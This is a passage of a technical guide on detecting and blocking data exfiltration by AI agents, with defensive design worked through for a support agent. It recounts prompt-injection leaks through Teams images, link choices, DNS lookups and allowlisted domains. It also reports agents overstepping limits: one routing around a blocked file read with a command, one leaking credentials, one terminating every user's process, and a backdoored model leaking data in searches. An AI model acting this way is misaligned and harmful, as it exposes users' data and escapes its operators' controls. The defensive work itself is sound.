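### Exports that bypass the model

A count of records in tool results also misses records that never reach the agent. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can save a query's result directly to a table in another project. The agent submits the query and receives a message that the job has finished, so all 4,000 records leave without entering the model's context.

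Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* documentation describes a deployed detector that raises a finding when an AI agent starts a BigQuery job that saves a resource outside the organisation or project. The finding identifies the source and destination tables and includes the query. The detector has no threshold for the number of rows, which is sensible because the destination is a clearer sign of trouble than the size. Google Cloud also lists related detectors for agents that extract BigQuery data or violate a network perimeter.

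The BigQuery detector reports the export but doesn't block it. It works from audit logs, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, and in the example finding the job has already succeeded. Staff then have to review the account's permissions and the logs and decide how to respond. A stop condition would have to use the same information before the job runs. The request normally includes the source and destination tables, so an enforcement point that can read the query could refuse it.

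Kravchenko and colleagues show that the usual check, which covers only what the session has already read, fails when a single call both reads and sends sensitive data. One of their test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in one call. The check finds nothing sensitive and allows the call, and the read is recorded only after the email has gone. Their system instead works out the label the session would have after the call and checks the recipient against that label. This depends on a correct declaration of what the tool reads. The system also checks the actual result, which protects later calls but can't undo the email.

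### A model's judgement of the whole run

A fixed rule can't take into account why the agent needed the data. For example, an agent that reads 80 customers' records to answer a ticket about one late parcel stays under a limit of 100 records, though a person reading the log would find that odd. A language model that reviews the run could also flag it.

Snowflake, a data-platform company, has built a detector of this kind called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. A small model screens the record of each agent's steps, and a stronger model then examines the suspicious runs, using added context such as the user's role and authority. Snowflake already uses the detector internally and plans to offer it to customers. All of the results below come from Snowflake itself.

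In about 12,000 runs by engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. Further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled a scan of the network. In daily use, the detector processes about 18,000 runs and flags under 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. Snowflake also tried it on about 6,000 sessions by security testers. At first the detector found risky activity by every tester, but it issued no alerts once it accounted for their authorisation.

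These results suggest that the detector raises few alarms, but they don't show how many leaks it would miss. It flagged every tester at least once, but that is little evidence of how many of the 6,000 sessions it recognised as risky. Three other models also reviewed every run, including those the detector had passed, and people examined the disagreements, but Snowflake gives no miss rate. Using context cleared the testers, but it could also clear a dishonest employee who has permission to handle customer data.

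When two of the three people flagged are innocent, an alert that an analyst reads is tolerable, but a rule that halts their work is much worse. A trigger must also fire before the email leaves, whereas the guard models that Feng and colleagues trained could examine the complete run. A model that reviews the run also reads the attacker's ticket, which may contain text meant to influence it. With a fixed rule, anyone can work out in advance whether it will fire, which helps the company test it but helps an attacker stay just below the limit.

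Fixed rules and a reviewing model can work together if the model is only allowed to make the rules stricter. If an attacker fools the model, the company loses an extra check, but the fixed limits still apply. SafeFlow similarly uses a language model to find evidence of sensitive content but doesn't let the model's explanation authorise a release.

### A trigger for the support agent

The first rule for the support agent allowed 20 customer records per session. The version below counts distinct customers, treats credentials separately and adds a daily total. Each stop lasts until it is released.

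| What happens | When the stop comes into force | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the credential store, or a scan finds a credential in any result | At the first read | All outbound actions |
| The agent reads a customer's record | At the first record | All outbound actions except email to the address on that record |
| The agent reads a second customer's record in the same session | At the second customer | All outbound actions |
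| The agent asks the database to export data directly to another system | Before the query runs, if the destination is outside the company | The export |
| The agent reads an internal source that has no label | At the first read | All outbound actions |
| The agent's sessions together reach 1,000 distinct customers in 24 hours | At the 1,000th customer | All outbound actions in any session that has read customer data |
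| A reviewing model flags the session | As soon as it does so | All outbound actions |

The customer-data team maintains the labels, and the security team sets the limits and reviews them against real sessions. Public web pages don't need a label to count as Public.

In the bad session, the export returns 4,000 customers, so the enforcement point blocks the email. In the good session, the agent reads one record and replies to the address on it. The rule also stops an attacker from having someone else's record sent to an address that isn't on it, which the limit of 20 would have allowed. The rule will still cause false stops. For example, a ticket about a gift may require the agent to look up both the buyer and the recipient, and the second lookup blocks the reply.

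## Deciding which actions count as outbound

Most of the stops in this rule block "all outbound actions", so the company has to decide which actions that phrase covers. A list containing only the email tool, the agent's only tool for sending messages, would miss the web-request tool, which developers tend to think of as a way to read pages. To read a page, the agent must send the page's address to the website, and the address can contain customer data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker who runs the site can therefore read the data in its logs, even if the page is blank.

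### Who can see the effect

Whether an action can leak data depends on who can observe it. The recipient and their mail provider can observe an email, whoever controls the receiving account can observe an upload, and the website's operator can observe a web request.

A search can leak data because the query reaches whoever runs the search service. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained hidden behaviour into a model so that it sent stored user data outside in requests that looked like ordinary searches. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a check that covers both searches and page visits in the company's Deep Research tool. If the check detects that information from the conversation would reach a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

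The agent's own reply can also be an outbound action. A chat app may load an image from an address in the reply, or fetch a linked page to show a preview. The app makes that request, so the agent's log contains no tool call for it. PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security risks, warns that link previews in apps such as Slack and Telegram contact the outside site without a click. An app posting to Slack can partly address this by turning off previews for its own messages, according to the researcher Johann Rehberger, cited in Willison (2024).

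Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address. The lookup can reach a server controlled by the owner of the site's name, so the name itself can carry information. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's supposedly isolated environment for running code still had a path to the internet. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* says the path was name lookups and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026. A stop condition should therefore refuse a web request before the lookup, because the lookup may already have sent the information by the time the computer tries to connect.

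On code and package services, a leak may be visible to anyone and may happen long after the agent's action. When a developer approves a command in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and chooses not to be asked again, the agent saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. This is a local write that nobody outside can see until someone publishes the folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, an application security company, found 104,185 public copies of this file, containing 2,539 sensitive secrets spread over about 2% of the repositories. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a similar leak through published software packages.

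Shared documents carry the same risk. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) warns that an agent reorganising folders can move a sensitive file to a place with looser permissions. The agent has then exposed the file without naming a recipient. Calendar invitations are another route, since they can carry text to every guest.

Passing sensitive data to another agent, which has its own tools, counts as outbound unless the same prohibitions apply to every agent that receives the data. If the support agent passes customer data to a scheduling agent, for example, the scheduling agent starts a separate session and may be free to send email. Two sessions may also share an unintended channel. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* describes a demonstration by Check Point in which ChatGPT took email data from a victim's connected Gmail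 account and relayed it to the attacker through a covert channel.

### A message to the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 agent that can send email, post in the workplace chat app Teams and work with files, using its user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent could message its own user without approval, and that users had no setting to change this.

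In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user had installed a skill (a file of instructions for the agent) that contained injected text. When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, the agent collected download links that anyone could use to fetch the user's files. It then posted a Teams message to the user containing images hosted on an outside server. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images and, in doing so, passed the download links to that server.

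The attack worked in all five trials run by PromptArmor, which sells protection against such risks. The same injected text worked with Claude Opus 4.7 selected as the model. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but even one success shows that the route existed.

A stop condition that checked only the recipient would have allowed this message, because it went to an employee. The data leaked later, when Teams displayed the message. After the trigger, the enforcement point should remove images and links from internal messages, or treat those messages as outbound.

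The trigger should also treat a request for a download link as access to the file. In this case, the message carried links to files, so a scan for personal data might have found nothing, and the agent could obtain the links without reading the files. PromptArmor notes that administrators can stop the agent from getting the links by blocking downloads for a whole site or for files with a particular sensitivity label. This restricts staff severely, because they can then view the files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in desktop Word or Excel.

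### The model provider

At every step, most agents send data to the outside company that runs their model. PromptArmor explains in its guide to Copilot Cowork that prompts and retrieved material leave Microsoft's infrastructure for Anthropic, whose Claude models do most of the agent's work. Anthropic handles the data as Microsoft's subcontractor.

A stop condition that blocks emails to outsiders must still allow calls to the model provider. Once the support agent has read a customer's record, its next model call sends that record to the provider. If the stop condition blocked that call, the agent could do nothing more, not even write the reply. The company must therefore check whether its contract with the provider covers customer data before it connects the database. If the contract doesn't, the company can run a model on its own machines or not give the agent access to the data.

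Credentials are a harder case. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an example, reported by the security vendor NordLayer, in which an engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file that held the access token it needed, along with production passwords and credentials for an internal human-resources system and a business-intelligence service. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When it worked on a fresh copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read), which exposed more passwords.

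This is a vendor's account of what its own monitoring product found, and TechRadar mentions no independent confirmation or misuse of the passwords. The assistant said it had leaked secrets into "this session's tool output", which suggests that the external service was the one running the model. If so, a stop condition would have come too late in all 10 sessions, because reading the file put the passwords in the context and the next model call sent them out. It would be better to keep the token in a separate program that makes the authorised request for the agent and returns only the result.

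### Three questions for each tool

To classify a tool, the company can ask:

1. Can the agent put text of its choice into the call?
2. Who can see the result now?
3. Who could see it later?

An action is outbound if the agent can choose the text and anyone outside the boundary can see the result, now or later. If nobody knows who could see the result, the company should treat the action as outbound. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page similarly advises administrators to avoid enabling an action that changes something, even for a trusted app, unless they can confirm that a malicious actor won't see the effect.

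"Text of its choice" has to include choices from a menu. Willison, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, describes how Anthropic stopped Claude's page-reading tool from opening addresses that the model had composed but still let it follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by the links it followed. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links. An agent can leak data through even a small menu if it uses the menu often enough. One choice among eight pages conveys at most three bits, but 100 such choices can convey 300 bits, or about 37 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for most passwords.

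Whether a tool that runs commands counts as outbound depends on everything those commands can reach. Willison describes a case in which Google's Antigravity coding tool blocked its file-reading functions from opening a protected file, and the model then planned to read the file with a command instead. A command tool with network access is therefore outbound, whatever its developers intended.

People should decide in advance which actions count as outbound and store those decisions with the tool's policy. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea have tested agents on "audience awareness", which includes telling internal readers from external ones (Singapore AISI, 2026). This skill is useful, but a planted ticket can mislead a model about who will read a message.

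For the support agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Can the agent choose the text? | Who can see it now? | Who could see it later? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | No, if the tool accepts only the number of an existing ticket | Support staff | The customer, if the system sends read notices | Internal, with read notices off |
| Query the customer database | Yes, in the query | Database staff | Anyone with access to the query logs | Internal, if the query can't export data |
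| Email a customer | Yes | The customer and their mail provider | Anyone to whom the customer forwards it | Outbound |
| Email a colleague | Yes | The colleague | An outside server, if the message loads images or link previews; outsiders, if the mailbox forwards automatically | Internal only for plain text without links, to a mailbox that doesn't forward outside |
| Make a web request | Yes, in the address and any form fields | The website's operator, and any site to which it redirects | Anyone with access to those sites' logs | Outbound |
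| Call the model | Yes, and the call includes the whole context | The model provider | Anyone the provider's contract allows | Internal only if the contract covers the data |

The last row isn't a tool, but it belongs in the table because it is the most frequent transfer of data in the session. The answers also need review when a tool's environment changes, even if its code doesn't. For example, a tool that writes internal ticket notes becomes outbound if the company starts showing those notes to customers.

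### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, which restricts many of these channels, on 13 February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI's help page lists these restrictions:

- **Web browsing:** ChatGPT reads only cached copies of pages, so results may be out of date or missing.
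- **Images:** ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary replies.
- **Deep Research and Agent Mode:** neither is available.
- **Canvas:** users can't let code that ChatGPT writes in this workspace access the network.
- **File downloads:** ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, though it can still use files that the user uploads.
- **Apps:** on personal and self-service business accounts, the mode blocks live access to external services and changes made through apps where these conflict with its protections.

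Cached browsing, for example, changes who can see an action. ChatGPT still requests a page, but the request stays inside OpenAI's network, so the website's operator never sees it. The support agent could read a courier's service notices the same way if the company saved a fresh copy every hour.

Memory, file uploads, image generation and conversation sharing still work in this mode. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings for permitted sites and types of request. In company-managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically disable every app, and administrators decide which apps and actions remain. If they leave on an app that can post where outsiders can read, data can still leave through that app.

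A fixed list of restrictions can also miss a feature. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point got around Lockdown Mode through pop-up windows in ChatGPT's web-page preview. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Willison still likes the design because the restrictions don't depend on an AI system's judgement, which an attacker could subvert. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

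An always-on restriction has a large advantage over a stop condition because it needs no trigger. It protects data that might not set one off, such as a medical detail the user typed into the chat or a file nobody labelled. It also avoids the problem of programs the agent started before the trigger, such as an open browser page. These may keep communicating afterwards, so a stop condition must close them or cut off their network access.

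The disadvantage is that the restriction applies even in sessions with nothing to protect. In Lockdown Mode, a user who wants live search results for a train timetable must give them up or turn the mode off. Users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, but this lifts the restrictions on everything in that chat. A release under a stop condition covers only specified data. For the support agent, the company could combine the two approaches by permanently disabling outside images and link previews, which the agent hardly needs, and letting the trigger control email and web requests.

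### Naming the permitted destinations

The simplest policy is to block every outbound action after the trigger. It needs no list of destinations that someone could get wrong. It suits a session that has read a credential, but it would block the reply in the good session. The alternative is to allow only named destinations. Rahman and Kim's allowlist worked because the attacker couldn't use the only site on it, but real services are often open to anyone, including the attacker.

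Willison records several cases in which data sent to an approved destination reached someone else. By default, Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only a short list of sites, including Anthropic's own service for developers. PromptArmor showed that an attacker with an account on that service could make the agent upload the victim's files to the account. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form on that domain could store data sent in an image request. Antigravity's default list included a site whose purpose is to record incoming requests. Salesforce still trusted a domain after letting its registration expire, and researchers registered it themselves.

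In the first two cases, the allowlist included a company's domain, but the data went to an attacker-controlled account on that domain. An allowlist entry for a shared service should therefore specify the account as well as the site. Restricting the type of request isn't enough, because the Google form accepted data through the kind of request browsers use to read a page. Allowlists also need regular review, since a domain can change owner.

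Another weakness, OpenAI warns, is that a link to a trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, so a check has to cover every address along the way. OpenAI also argues that a strict list of sites produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. It therefore checks the exact address, and lets the agent load a page without asking if an independent web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already recorded that address. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain data from it.

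This rule works well for public articles but poorly for pages about one person. A parcel-tracking page's address may contain the parcel's number, so a public index probably won't include the page. The support agent would need either a warning for each parcel or a different arrangement.

A narrower tool solves the problem. The agent asks for the delivery status of the order it has open, and ordinary software takes the tracking number from the database and contacts the courier. The agent writes no part of the address, and the courier learns only that someone is checking a parcel it already carries, so the tool can remain available after the agent has read a customer's record.

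The software should also send replies to the email address in the customer's record, and the agent must not be able to edit that address. Otherwise a ticket could ask the agent to change the address to an attacker's and then send the order details, and the allowlist would approve the attacker's address as the customer's own.

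## Keeping the session record and enforcing the stop

Once the company has chosen its triggers and classified its tools, it needs software that applies the rule to every tool call. The software stores three values for each session: the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read, a flag that prohibits all sending, and a list of recipients the agent may still write to. The list lets the support agent reply to the customer whose record it has opened.

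### The algorithm

```
when a session starts:
    level      = Public
    no_send    = false
    recipients = everyone

before each call:
    if the tool is outbound and no release covers the call:
        if no_send: refuse
        if level >= Confidential and
           any recipient of the call is not in recipients: refuse
    run the call

after each read, before the model receives the result:
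    level      = max(level, resource.level)
    no_send    = no_send OR resource.no_send
    recipients = recipients ∩ resource.recipients
```

The symbol ∩ keeps only the recipients on both lists. The levels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. A customer's record is Confidential, and its list contains only the email address in that record. A credential is Restricted and sets the flag. An unlabeled internal source also sets the flag. If someone labels a source Confidential but forgets its list, the software treats the list as empty, so the mistake causes a false stop instead of a leak. For a web request, the recipient is the website's operator, who isn't on any customer's list.

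The two support-agent sessions then run as follows:

| Step | Level afterwards | no_send | Recipients left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good session:** read the ticket | Internal | false | Everyone | Allowed |
| Read one customer's record | Confidential | false | That customer | Allowed |
| Email that customer | Confidential | false | That customer | Sent |
| **Bad session:** read the ticket | Internal | false | Everyone | Allowed |
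| Export 4,000 records | Confidential | false | Nobody | Allowed |
| Email an outside address | Confidential | false | Nobody | Refused |

No address appears in all 4,000 records, so the export leaves the list empty. Fetching the records one at a time usually empties the list by the second customer, unless the two customers share an address, as a couple might. The support agent's trigger counts distinct customers and would stop the session even then, so software that follows the trigger exactly must also keep that count. When the daily total reaches its limit, or a reviewing model flags the session, the software sets no_send directly.

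If a single call both reads and sends data, the software has to check the recipient against what the session record would be after the read. Kravchenko and colleagues' system does this.

### Why the record can only tighten

Suppose the record holds level L, flag p and recipient list R. The agent then reads a resource with level ℓ, flag q and list S. The new record is:

> L′ = max(L, ℓ), so L′ ≥ L
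>
> p′ = p OR q, so p′ is true whenever p is true
>
> R′ = R ∩ S, so R′ ⊆ R

The check refuses a send if the flag is set, or if the level is at least Confidential and a recipient is missing from the list. Reads can't clear the flag, lower the level or add a recipient to the list, so after the check refuses a send, the software keeps refusing that send until someone grants a release. The three operations that update the record give the same result whatever order the reads happen in.

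Schneider and colleagues state the same property for the level and flag in their system. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about policies for a single call. Once the data owner's policy permits the call, adding a further restriction can't widen what the agent may do or see. They note that the result doesn't limit what a model can infer from several calls together.

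A record that only tightens can still be wrong. Its protection depends on three assumptions:

- **The labels are correct.** If someone labels a copy of the customer table Public, reading it leaves the record unchanged and the agent can email the contents to anyone.
- **Every relevant call passes the enforcement point.** If the agent can run a command that contacts a website directly, the check never takes place. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, make this an explicit condition of their guarantee.
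- **The model can't edit the record.** This includes indirect edits. A command tool that runs under the same account as the enforcement software might be able to open the file that holds the record and change it.

The model must not choose its own session number, since it could supply a new one and get an empty record. Millstone and colleagues address a similar risk with agent identities. In their system, the platform attaches the identity to each call, outside the arguments the model writes, because an agent could otherwise avoid the stricter policy written for it.

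### The Dynamic Security Control Compositor

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor, by Schneider and colleagues, keeps a level and a flag for each session, as the algorithm above does, and also checks the agent's set of tools before the session starts. It takes its ordered levels from Bell-LaPadula but removes the exemption for trusted subjects. Nothing can lower the level or clear the flag during a session.

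Every tool has a policy with six parts. The catalogue that the researchers used for testing includes these two:

| Part | Meaning | Database query | Cloud upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control bindings | Security controls that apply, each set to Allow, Restrict or Deny | Access enforcement, least privilege | Boundary protection, encryption and others |
| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool handles | Confidential | Public |
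| Transmission prohibition | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation | No | No |
| Flow direction | Where the tool can move data | Internal only | Outbound |
| Network zones | Where the tool may run | Not listed | Not listed |
| Session lifetime | The longest session the tool allows | 24 hours | 4 hours |

The controls come from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. Before a session, the Compositor combines the policies of all the requested tools in four steps:

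1. It rejects sets that contradict themselves, for example if one policy prohibits external transmission and another explicitly permits use on the public internet.
2. For each control, it takes the strictest setting that any tool has.
3. It takes the highest classification, applies a transmission prohibition if any tool has one, and keeps only the network zones that all the tools share. It rejects the set if no zone remains. It also rejects any set with an outbound tool if there is a prohibition or if the highest classification is Confidential or above.
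4. It rejects a set with an outbound tool and a classification above Public if a control on boundaries or information flow is set to Deny.

A set that passes gets the shortest session lifetime of any of its tools.

The Compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool needs a classification as high as the highest in the session, so a Public web client can't join a session with a Confidential database. Taint mode skips this check but keeps the others. When the researchers tried every pair of the catalogue's 16 policies, clearance mode blocked 79.2% and taint mode 42.5%. They illustrate taint mode with a Public web client that processes Confidential data, but the third step would still reject that combination because the web client in their catalogue is outbound.

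During the session, the Compositor raises the level and sets the flag after each read. Before each call it applies three guards, and it ends the session if any of these conditions holds:

- The session's flag is set and the requested tool is outbound.
- The resource that the agent is about to access prohibits transmission, and the chain of tools includes an outbound one.
- The combined policy from before the session prohibits transmission, and the requested tool is outbound.

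The guard that uses the combined policy should rarely need to block anything, because the third step has already rejected any set with both a prohibition and an outbound tool. It could help if the agent somehow gained a tool after that check.

### Testing the Compositor against its own scenarios

Schneider and colleagues illustrate the guards with three scenarios, all of which use tools from the catalogue:

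- **Research:** an agent reads public documents, queries a product catalogue, runs an analysis script and posts a summary to Slack. All the data is Public, and the session finishes normally.
- **Salaries:** this is the salary example from the discussion of labels. The query succeeds, then the Compositor blocks the cloud upload and ends the session.
- **Legal memo:** an agent's first call reads a Restricted memo with a transmission prohibition. Its next call tries to reach an external service, and the Compositor blocks it.

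Under the published rules, none of these sessions could start. In the salaries scenario, clearance mode rejects the tool set because the database tool is Confidential and the upload tool is only Public. Taint mode rejects it because it contains both a Confidential tool and an outbound tool. The harmless research session fails for the same reasons. The pre-session check uses the most sensitive data a tool may handle, so the database tool counts as Confidential even if the agent will only look up products.

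Choosing other tools from the catalogue would not solve the problem. Of the 69 pairs of policies that taint mode permits, 66 combine two internal-only policies and three combine two Public ones. In either mode, therefore, an agent can't have both an outbound tool and a tool classified above Public. The email policy is incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue, and the fourth step as written would reject even a session whose only tool is email.

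The salaries scenario also conflicts with the guard on prohibited resources. Elsewhere in the paper, "chain" means the set of tools approved for the session. That set includes the upload tool, so the guard would end the session at the salary query, yet in the scenario the query succeeds. If "chain" instead means the calls made so far, the guard allows the query. But then, if an agent posted a harmless message to Slack and later read salary data, the guard would end its session even though nothing had leaked.

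Schneider and colleagues chose the scenarios mainly to demonstrate the guard that checks the session's flag, and they don't explain how the sessions passed the earlier check. The scenarios make sense if that check is off and the guard on prohibited resources is absent. When that check is on, the runtime guards mostly protect against incorrect tool policies, such as a file reader classified Public that opens a Restricted document.

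The update rule is sound, but the company should not copy the whole design for the support agent, because that agent needs both the database and email. It could use a pre-session check to reject tool combinations that no task needs, and rely on the session record for the rest. The runtime check should use the level as well as the flag, so that data doesn't get out if someone forgets to set the flag.

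The researchers tested the pre-session check on every pair and triple in their catalogue, but demonstrated the runtime guards only in the three scenarios. They report no test with a live agent or an attacker.

### Flags, ordered rules and data trails

The Compositor's flag is one of several ways to make permission to send depend on what the agent has already read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system in which one component makes each decision and existing controls on the network, identities, devices and data enforce it. The deciding component has access to the session's history, so once an agent has read confidential content, a rule can forbid external sending for the rest of the session, even though the same send would be allowed without that earlier read.

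Tallam treats this as a case of separation of privilege, an old security principle. Conditions on the session's state, which Tallam calls predicates, stop an agent from combining capabilities that are dangerous together. For the support agent, this has the same effect as setting no_send. The approach can also cover combinations unrelated to leaks, such as creating a supplier and then approving a payment to it.

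Existing policy engines usually evaluate each request separately. Tallam argues that passing them the session's state with each request harms both correctness and performance. That seems too strong for a plain stop condition, whose state is only a level, a flag and a short list. Millstone and colleagues include trusted outside state among the inputs to their policy model. It is harder to make sure the state is up to date when the engine uses it.

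Tallam tested the core of a policy engine. The core made decisions in single-digit microseconds, which shows that such a check can be fast, and it correctly narrowed delegated authority in every trial. Tallam leaves testing the full system on a live-agent benchmark to future work, and supports claims about the system's correctness with structural arguments rather than formal proofs.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, use explicit rules about the order of calls. The rule for one of their examples amounts to this:

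The system should block the workflow if one call reads sensitive data, a later call updates an external project, and no exception allows the transfer.

In the example, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools pass a security review, and the task permits each call on its own. ToolGuardian blocks the workflow because the GitHub update comes after the database read.

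Ordered rules can be more precise than a flag. For example, the company could allow order data to go to a courier's system but not to GitHub. But each kind of read and each kind of send needs a rule. The GitHub rule covers web requests that change something on a remote service, so without another rule, the agent could still send out customer data by putting it in the address of a page it requests. A flag that applies to every outbound tool doesn't have this gap if the company has classified the tools correctly.

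Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on 20 scenarios, eight of which had several steps. They wrote the full rules as formal logic, ordinary code and instructions to a language model, and all three versions gave the correct result in every scenario. When they removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary code, it still gave the correct result in all 12 single-call scenarios but wrongly allowed four of the eight with several steps. The language model without explicit rules got 15 of the 20 right.

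These comparisons support checking history, but they don't show how well ToolGuardian would work against new attacks. The researchers wrote the scenarios alongside the rules, and they acknowledge that the perfect score mainly shows that the code matches the intended policy.

*SafeFlow* instead follows data from agent to agent. In one example, an agent reads a configuration file that contains an access token, a second agent rewrites the token, and a third prepares an email. The system labels the original request and the file, then copies those labels to each message and rewrite. It holds the email until it has examined the whole workflow, then discards it because it carries a credential label and is addressed to an outside recipient.

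*SafeFlow* has the largest test of the three systems. Across 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 69.3% of runs without a defence and 12.7% with it. The tasks include risky code and harmful web browsing as well as leaks, so the 12.7% doesn't measure leaks alone. In a smaller analysis of cases where each step looked acceptable on its own, *SafeFlow* blocked 28 of the 32 that involved stolen credentials.

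Some attacks still succeed, partly because language models do some of the labelling and reconstruct what each agent was doing. The final rules are fixed, but they can only use the labels they receive. A read and a later send may also look unrelated if the log doesn't link them. To prevent this, the design requires trusted software around each tool to record which agent made the call and which earlier step led to it. The software holds any risky send that has no clear origin.

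A session-wide record can be used to restrict every send after a sensitive read, without having to link each send to the sensitive data. This makes the restriction harder to evade, but it also stops sends unrelated to that data.

FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, also tracks dependencies, but without asking a model to interpret them. It assumes that each model message depends on everything in the history the model received. For one agent with a continuous history, this gives almost the same result as a session record, since every email after a sensitive read depends on that read. The results differ when several agents have separate histories, because one agent's read then affects other agents only if they receive something from that agent.

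FORGE, which uses a network of such dependencies, stopped a leak in a small test with GPT-4.1-mini. An agent summarised a document whose hidden instructions asked for top-secret data. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent leaked the data in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing and still sent a harmless internal email in all five. One of the policies tested used the narrower trigger, which requires both untrusted text and sensitive data and so doesn't protect against mistakes or insiders.

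### Where to put the check

The company can put the enforcement point in the agent's own software, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in a proxy that handles its network traffic. Each sees different things:

| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Tool calls, messages between agents and the agent's replies | Connections made by programs that the agent starts |
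| Tool gateway | The full request and result for every tool behind it | Local files and commands, and the agent's replies |
| Network proxy | Connections from any program on the machine | Local reads, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic |

FORGE works inside the agent software. It adds code at the points where the software calls the model or runs a tool, and this code pauses each call until it receives a decision. This gives FORGE a detailed history, but the guarantee holds only if the added code covers every relevant point. A new version of the agent software could introduce a route that the code doesn't cover.

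Millstone and colleagues built a gateway that translates each call into a typed description of the action, the resource and the fields involved, so that a policy can distinguish reading one customer's record from exporting the table. The gateway keeps the database credential, so the agent can't connect to the database directly. If the gateway can't establish the agent's identity or evaluate the policy, it refuses the call. A gateway for the support agent should also refuse outbound calls when it can't read the session record.

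A gateway can also remove sensitive fields before the model sees them. If the agent asks when an order will arrive, the gateway can return the delivery date without the customer's name or address. The agent can't copy the removed fields, so the label for the remaining data may allow it to keep working.

Hidden data can still affect the agent's answers. In tests with simulated versions of the business services Jira and ServiceNow, four final answers contained an exact protected value that had never reached the model. In another trial, the agent learned something from the number of rows left after filtering. A gateway that returns a count of hidden records should therefore label the count as sensitive too.

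The evaluation included 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, 57.6% of trials without the gateway had a recorded failure, such as protected data reaching the model or a forbidden change, compared with 0.2% of trials with it. This is good evidence for checking calls and filtering results outside the model, but the evaluation did not test stop conditions because it excluded rules that depend on earlier events. Millstone and colleagues report that their private production system has such rules, but they don't offer it as evidence.

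A company that adds a gateway to existing tools may also lack the information to label the tools' results. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare the structure of its output, but Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers did so. For the rest, someone has to write a description of the output structure and keep it current.

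The support agent's company would do best to combine a gateway with a network proxy. The gateway keeps the session record and handles the database, email and web-request tools. The proxy blocks every other connection, including those from commands and browser pages. If the company later needs to allow some direct connections, it can run each session in a separate container so that the proxy can match each connection to its session record. The agent's replies pass through neither component, so the software that displays them needs to check them separately.

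### Calls that run at the same time

Agents can request several tool calls at once. Suppose the support agent asks the database to save 4,000 records in a file and, in the same step, asks the email tool to send that file. The model can do this without seeing the records because the email refers to the file by name. If the software checks both calls before either runs, the session record is still empty and both calls pass.

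Updating the record before the model receives a result prevents a simpler race, in which the model reads the data and sends it before the update has been saved. It doesn't prevent the leak through the file. For that, the software has to handle the calls of each session in a fixed order:

1. When it approves a read, it raises the record immediately, using the label of the requested resource. It updates the record again if the result turns out to be more sensitive.
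2. It checks each outbound call against the latest record.
3. If an outbound call is already running, a sensitive read waits until that call has finished.

If the software checks the export first, it refuses the email. If it checks the email first, the export waits, so the email tool has no file to attach. This adds some delay, and a failed read may raise the record unnecessarily.

When an agent attempts an action, FORGE identifies the message that requested it and waits until it has received every earlier event on which that message depends before deciding on the action. But FORGE doesn't treat two calls requested in the same message as dependent on each other. Unless the policy links them through the shared file, the history alone wouldn't show that the email contains the export.

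Millstone and colleagues set a stricter condition for rules that use history. The gateway must read one saved version of the history and make the relevant decisions one at a time. The same applies to the support agent's daily total. If 50 sessions each read the total as 990 and then each open a different new customer's record, the agent reaches 1,040 customers before any session detects that the total has passed the limit of 1,000. One shared counter has to approve each new customer in turn.

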